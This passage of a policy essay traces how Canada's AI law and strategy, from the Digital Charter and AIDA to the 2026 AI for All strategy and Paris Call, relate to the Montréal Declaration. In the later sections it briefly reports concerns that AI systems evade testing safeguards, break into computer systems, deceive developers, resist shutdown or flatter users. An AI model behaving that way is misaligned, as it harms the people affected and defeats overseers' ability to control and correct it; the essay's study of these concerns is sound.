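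The Charter differs from the Declaration more than it resembles it. Both have ten principles, but that is not evidence that the Charter drew on the Declaration. The Charter's principles never mention AI, and none covers solidarity, strong environmental sustainability or keeping humans responsible for decisions. But the Charter is clearer about who must act. Three of its principles begin with what "the Government of Canada will" do, and the tenth promises penalties for breaking the laws that support the others. Those laws did not yet exist in 2019, and The Logic's *Breaking down Ottawa's new digital charter* noted that the government was unlikely to pass any before the October election. The first bill to carry the Charter's name, C-11, was introduced in November 2020 but died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. Its successor, C-27, was introduced in 2022.

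### Testimony and the Advisory Council

Dilhac testified about the Declaration to the House of Commons ethics committee in 2019. In the opening statement, published on openparliament.ca, Dilhac said the Declaration was meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation. The planned industrial standards would also apply to AI in public administration, and the team hoped to consult citizens across Canada on human rights in a digital society.

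The committee therefore knew about the Declaration and what its organisers hoped it would achieve. But a committee of MPs can only make recommendations, and the Digital Charter came from a minister whose consultations had closed the previous autumn. The statement is evidence that the organisers tried to influence federal law, but not that they succeeded.

The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence was closer to the department. The government created it in May 2019 to draw on experts from business, universities and civil society, and Bengio, one of the Declaration's drafters, co-chaired it. This link to the Declaration cannot explain the Charter, because the government described the council as "recently announced" on the day it launched the Charter. Bengio's role is also weak evidence that the Declaration had influence there, since a government looking for AI experts in Canada would have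 called on him anyway.

The council's later work included public education, on which one of its working groups reported in Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Apprendre ensemble pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* (2022). Clause 2.4 of the Declaration also calls for digital literacy, but so did participants in the 2018 federal consultations.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

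The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the federal text from this period that most resembles the Declaration. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, brought it into force on 1 April 2019 and has amended it several times since. A department must first fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score puts the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high and irreversible impact, and the department's duties increase with the level.

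Suppose a department uses software to help assess disability benefit claims and turns down one man's claim. Under clause 5.8 of the Declaration, he should know if an AI system made the decision. The Directive's notice rules go further and also cover systems that only assist an official. Clause 5.2 would give him reasons in language he understands. Similarly, the Directive requires the department to give him a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached its decision, and to tell him how he can challenge it.

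The Declaration and the Directive differ more on code. Clause 5.5 of the Declaration would give everyone access to the code of decision-making algorithms used by public authorities, except where misuse would be dangerous. The Directive tells departments to release custom code that the government owns, with exceptions that include classified material. If a supplier owns the software, a person affected by its decisions may never see the code, although the department must keep the right to inspect it.

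Clause 9.2 calls for a human to make the final decision wherever someone's quality of life is at stake. The Directive requires this only at its two highest levels and allows fully automated decisions at the lower two. A department could rate the effect of a six-week delay in a benefit payment as moderate and reversible, but the delay would probably fall under 9.2 for a man who pays his rent from that benefit.

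The Directive is unlikely to have drawn on the Declaration's final text, because Treasury Board officials circulated drafts of the Directive for comment during 2018, before the Declaration's final clauses came out in December. They could have read the 2017 draft, but it consisted of general statements under seven values and had nothing as specific as the Directive's four levels. Canadian administrative law is a more likely common source for some of the overlap, since courts already required officials to act fairly and, in many cases, to give reasons. The connection is therefore only a resemblance. In practice, the Directive matters more to someone whose claim is refused because, unlike the Declaration, it binds the department.

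### GPAI, from proposal to merger

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began as a project of the Canadian and French governments. Canada held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, in 2018, and France held it in 2019. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron proposed an international body on AI around the G7 summit at Charlevoix, Québec, in June 2018.

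The G7 leaders' vision for AI from that summit, published by the Government of Canada (2018), refers to a statement on AI from Montréal. This is a statement by the G7's innovation ministers, who had met in the city earlier that year, and is easy to confuse with the Declaration.

On 6 December 2018, two days after the Declaration's launch, Trudeau presented the plan at a G7 conference in Montréal as an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. The Government of Canada's draft founding text, the *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 16 May 2019.

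This draft lists ten shared values and does not name the Montréal Declaration. It resembles the Declaration in mentioning well-being, diversity, democracy and sustainable development, and in requiring participants to read the values together because some may conflict. Its other values suit a group of governments and include economic growth, the free market, international scientific collaboration and the United Nations' development goals. Participants would also review the text within three years of the panel's launch, whereas the Declaration sets no date for its own revision. Words such as "inclusion" and "well-being" were common in AI policy by 2019, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the draft drew on the Declaration.

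The panel had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) by the time it started work. The United States had resisted the plan and joined only weeks before the launch on 15 June 2020. The founders were 14 countries and the European Union. In their joint statement (Partenariat mondial sur l'intelligence artificielle, 2020), they promised to support responsible, human-centred AI in line with the Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD also provided GPAI's secretariat.

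Two centres of expertise supported GPAI's working groups. The Paris centre covered innovation and the future of work, and the Montréal centre covered data governance and responsible AI. Bengio was the first Montréal co-chair of the responsible AI group. Catherine Régis, a law professor at Université de Montréal and a researcher at Mila, took up the role in January 2022 for a term to 2024, according to the CNW press release *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022). Bengio and Régis are both among the Declaration's 18 credited drafters.

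This is the best evidence of a connection. The connection came through the drafters, who brought their experience of the Declaration to a group working on the same subject. But the two governments had proposed the body and chosen its form through the G7. Montréal's claim to a centre rested on its researchers and institutes, which would have made it an obvious choice even without the Declaration. The press release about Régis gives her posts at Mila and the university as her credentials. The Declaration may have strengthened the city's reputation for AI ethics, which would have helped, but nobody has shown that it affected the decision.

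GPAI grew to 29 members, and in July 2024 it agreed with the OECD to merge their work in an integrated partnership that keeps the GPAI name and includes the members of both. Canada and France backed the change that September in a joint declaration (Government of Canada, 2024), in which they credit their G7 presidencies with launching GPAI and mention the centre in Montréal. The two governments cite the OECD Recommendation, the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, the G20's AI principles and a partnership on information and democracy for the values behind their cooperation, but they do not cite the Montréal Declaration.

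## Federal AI law and strategy, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, the federal government first tried to place general duties on companies that build or sell AI. François-Philippe Champagne, then the ISED minister, introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

### What AIDA would have required

AIDA mainly covered "high-impact" AI systems. A company first had to determine whether its system was high-impact and record its reasons, according to *Summary of regulatory requirements under AIDA*, a table of the bill's duties. If the system was high-impact, the company had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, keep records and notify the minister of serious harm. The minister could demand the records, order an audit on suspicion of a breach, and halt a system that posed a serious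 risk of imminent harm.

Under AIDA, for example, a firm selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to check it for bias against women, reduce any bias it found and keep proof that it had done so. Clause 6.1 of the Declaration also rules out such bias, but AIDA would have made the firm responsible for checking and liable to fines if it did not.

The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, which ISED expected to take about two years after the bill passed. MPs therefore had to consider the bill without knowing whether it would cover a résumé filter, a chatbot or a film recommender. The government answered that regulations are easier to update than statutes. ChatGPT's release, five months after the bill's introduction, gave this argument some support but also showed how much the bill had left open. In autumn 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that named seven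 classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose models.

ISED held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. It later counted more than 300 meetings about the bill, most of them with businesses. Civil liberties groups, unions and academics asked the government to withdraw AIDA and start again. They objected that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also police it, that the bill defined harm as harm to individuals and so missed damage to communities or elections, and that it exempted federal departments. Some technology companies complained that the duties were too heavy. Bengio urged MPs to pass the bill quickly and improve it later.

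A House of Commons committee was still working through the privacy part of C-27 when the governor general prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, at Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends a session and its unfinished government bills, so AIDA died without a vote on its final wording.

### A voluntary code and a safety institute

In Montréal on 27 September 2023, Champagne had introduced a stopgap, the *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems*. Companies that sign it agree to assess foreseeable harms, test their systems before deployment, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and label those that people could mistake for a human. For systems open to the public, they also agree to outside audits before release and a way to detect AI-generated content, such as a watermark. Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, and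 the telecommunications company Telus were among the first to sign. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, refused and said Canada needed builders more than referees.

The code is more specific than the Declaration about what developers should do and when. Like the Declaration, it carries no penalties, and the government wrote it to last only until AIDA took effect. Because AIDA never became law, the code was left as the main federal text on AI safety addressed to companies.

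The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024, with $50 million over five years. The institute funds research on AI risks through CIFAR and runs government projects through the National Research Council. Canada and France had agreed that September to work together on evaluating AI models, according to the Government of Canada. The institute can study models and publish its findings, but it has no power to demand access to a model or block its release.

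### The consultation of October 2025

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence that May. Solomon soon said the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits.

In a 30-day consultation on a new national strategy, ISED put a questionnaire online and asked a task force of experts to collect ideas from their own networks. The government reports in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that it received more than 11,000 submissions and that the task force grew to 28 members. One member, who worked on the theme of safety and public trust, was Joëlle Pineau, a drafter of the Declaration who had become Cohere's chief AI officer. Pineau is a direct personal link to the Declaration, although Cohere's importance to the government would explain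 the appointment just as well.

More than a hundred civil society groups and academics signed an open letter against the process. They said a month was too short and industry had too much weight on the task force, and argued that the questionnaire presupposed wider use of AI. Some of them later organised their own "People's Consultation on AI".

The federal exercise drew about 20 times as many responses as the 2018 workshops had participants. But people answered the questionnaire alone, and the workshop participants had to discuss their cases together. The critics' point about the questions also applies to the workshops.

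### "AI for All"

Carney announced the delayed strategy, *AI for All*, at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026, and Solomon presented it in Montréal the next day (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The strategy includes $2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, 2026). The largest amounts are $700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power, $500 million for regional programmes that help businesses use AI, and a $500 million fund that can buy shares in Canadian AI firms.

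The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent. It expects up to 250,000 new jobs from adoption by 2031, and up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people. The strategy's other main aim is sovereignty. It promises a public supercomputer and data centres under Canadian control, so that a foreign government cannot cut off services Canadians rely on.

The word "responsible" still appears often, once in a heading about rewarding investors for "responsible risk-taking", but "trust" has replaced it as the leading idea. The Government of Canada reasons that people must trust AI before they will use it, and must use it before the country can benefit. It cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. Businesses seem to face a different obstacle. In the government's own figures, 78 per cent of firms that have not adopted AI told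 Statistics Canada they did not see how it would help their goods or services. Better safety rules would do little to persuade those firms. The government's reasoning also treats safety as a means to adoption, whereas clause 8.3 of the Declaration makes it a condition that a system must meet whether or not it increases adoption.

The safety measures include another $50 million for the AI Safety Institute, about 2 per cent of the total. The government also plans a certification programme for trustworthy products, work on watermarks, and human oversight of "meaningful decisions" in federal services. None of these measures requires developers to do anything before release. Riehl noted the lack of detail on privacy and regulation, and Carney replied that more would come within weeks.

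The strategy names the Declaration once, in a passage on global alliances. There the government cites the "Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI" and the formation of GPAI as proof that Canada has led the world on AI governance before, and recommends exporting Canadian AI "products and principles". Few federal policy documents mention the Declaration by name, but this one refers to none of its principles or clauses, and none of the planned actions cites it. The passage also credits Canada with a document that a university and a provincial research funder produced.

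The strategy's position on openness is close to the Declaration's clauses 5.10 and 6.7. Canada plans to lead an international effort to fund open-source AI, which the government values because it lowers costs, allows outside scrutiny and avoids dependence on a few suppliers. The section on open source does not mention misuse, so it has no counterpart to clause 8.2, on restricting dangerous algorithms.

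### Two bills in June 2026

Bill C-34, the first of the promised rules, was introduced on 10 June, six days after the strategy. It would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, lower the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, welcomed the bill but said its effect would depend on details still to be worked out. That was also a main objection to AIDA. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to go further and address sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users.

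Solomon introduced Bill C-36, a privacy bill, on 15 June. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes that it is the third attempt in six years to replace the federal privacy law for businesses. The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set stricter standards for children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). According to Gowling WLG, it contains no separate AI law but has provisions on automated decisions, and its maximum fine would be $25 million or 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater.

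A single new commission would enforce both bills, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) objects that this takes enforcement away from the independent privacy commissioner, and expects the law to take effect only around 2030. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) indicates that MPs left for the summer without debating the bill at second reading.

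Both bills deal with harms that people already recognise, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a company that sells a child's data. That partly answers Raso's complaint that the Declaration focused only on the future. But they are narrower than AIDA, which would also have applied to a faulty diagnostic system that was not a chatbot and leaked no data.

### The UN statement and the Paris Call

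Canada used more urgent language abroad that autumn. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries issued a joint statement on 22 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The leaders warned that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes certain levels of capability. President Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI in a speech the same day.

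Solomon told reporters on 23 September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). When asked whether Canada was leading, he turned to domestic policy, although the government's strategy had promised three months earlier that Canada would "continue to lead".

On 9 November Carney signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration organised by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the countries and omits Japan's Sakana AI from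 the companies. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch text adds verification.

The Paris Call addresses loss of control and open-weight models, on which the Declaration is silent or vague. It names loss of control as a risk, and developers promise mechanisms to shut down models, even during training and internal use. The promise covers only operations "within their control", so it does not cover copies of a model whose weights a company has published. Developers also acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from such models, and say they want to address this while keeping the benefits of open weights. Like the Declaration, the Paris Call gives no method for deciding when the risk should outweigh the benefits.

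CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced.

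### How Bengio's concerns moved

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council the day after the joint statement, and his non-profit, LawZero, endorsed the Paris Call. In 2018 his public warnings were mostly about what people would do with AI. He spoke about autonomous weapons, discrimination, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. The Declaration covers all of these in some form.

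ChatGPT changed Bengio's view of when human-level AI might arrive. He said in 2023 that he had expected it to be decades away and now thought it might be much closer. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, first published in full in January 2025.

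LawZero, which he founded in Montréal later that year, works on AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check the actions of systems that do. It was motivated by the concern that a capable system may deceive its developers or resist being switched off. The Declaration's clauses on human decision-making assume that the system will carry out the human's decision.

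Bengio has kept his older concerns, including concentrated power, but he now proposes different remedies. In 2018 he backed voluntary principles, and he has since argued for binding national law and international controls. The UN statement and the Paris Call are closer to these later views than to the Declaration, which helps explain why Canada could promote AI safety abroad in 2026 without citing it.

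### Clause 8.3 from AIDA to Paris

Clause 8.3 of the Declaration requires developers to test a system before release and to let public authorities examine the tests. No federal instrument since 2022 has put both requirements into force.

| Instrument | Tests before release | Access for authorities | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, as introduced in 2022 | Implied by the duty to assess and reduce risks | Minister could demand records and order audits | Binding, but never passed |
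| Voluntary code, 2023 | Yes, with outside audits for public systems | None promised | None |
| *AI for All*, 2026 | No duty | Safety Institute evaluations, with no right of access | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Independent evaluation "where appropriate", at no fixed stage | Oversight by national authorities | None |

Suppose a company is about to release a general model that can find and exploit flaws in a hospital's network. AIDA would have covered the model only if the regulations had classed it as high-impact. Champagne's amendments would have come closer to principle 8.3, because they required developers of general-purpose models to test their safeguards before release. A company that had signed the code would run the tests but could withhold the results from the government. *AI for All* would let the Safety Institute evaluate the model early if the company agreed, or after release if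 it did not.

The Paris Call has the strongest wording of the three texts now in use. Its signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Canada has set no binding standard of this kind for general models, so there is little for a company to comply with. Signatories also promise to support outside evaluators, but the same sentence qualifies this with both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". Even that promise would not apply if the company in the example were Google or Meta.

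### The argument over a lighter approach

The government has a reasonable case for holding back. Companies abroad build most of the advanced models that Canadians use, and Solomon argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints. A Canadian law could burden domestic companies such as Cohere and have little effect on developers in California. Standards shared with allies might influence large developers more than rules for a market of about 40 million people. AIDA also tried to cover everything at once and never came into force, so separate bills on privacy and chatbots may protect people sooner. In *AI for All*, the government presents this approach as a tradition of "pragmatic regulation" that governs AI without smothering innovation.

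Critics reply that voluntary promises work least well on the companies most likely to cause trouble, because those companies can decline to sign or stop complying. Separate bills also leave gaps between them.

The government's argument is strong against rules on how to design a frontier model, which Canada could hardly enforce alone, but weaker against 8.3. Large developers already test their models, and the companies in the Paris Call have agreed to disclose known risks, so showing the test results to the Safety Institute before a Canadian launch would take little extra work. Some might still delay the launch, as Google did with its Bard chatbot, which reached Canada only in February 2024, months after most other countries. A delay would hurt Canadian businesses somewhat, but the government has given them until 2034 to reach its adoption target.
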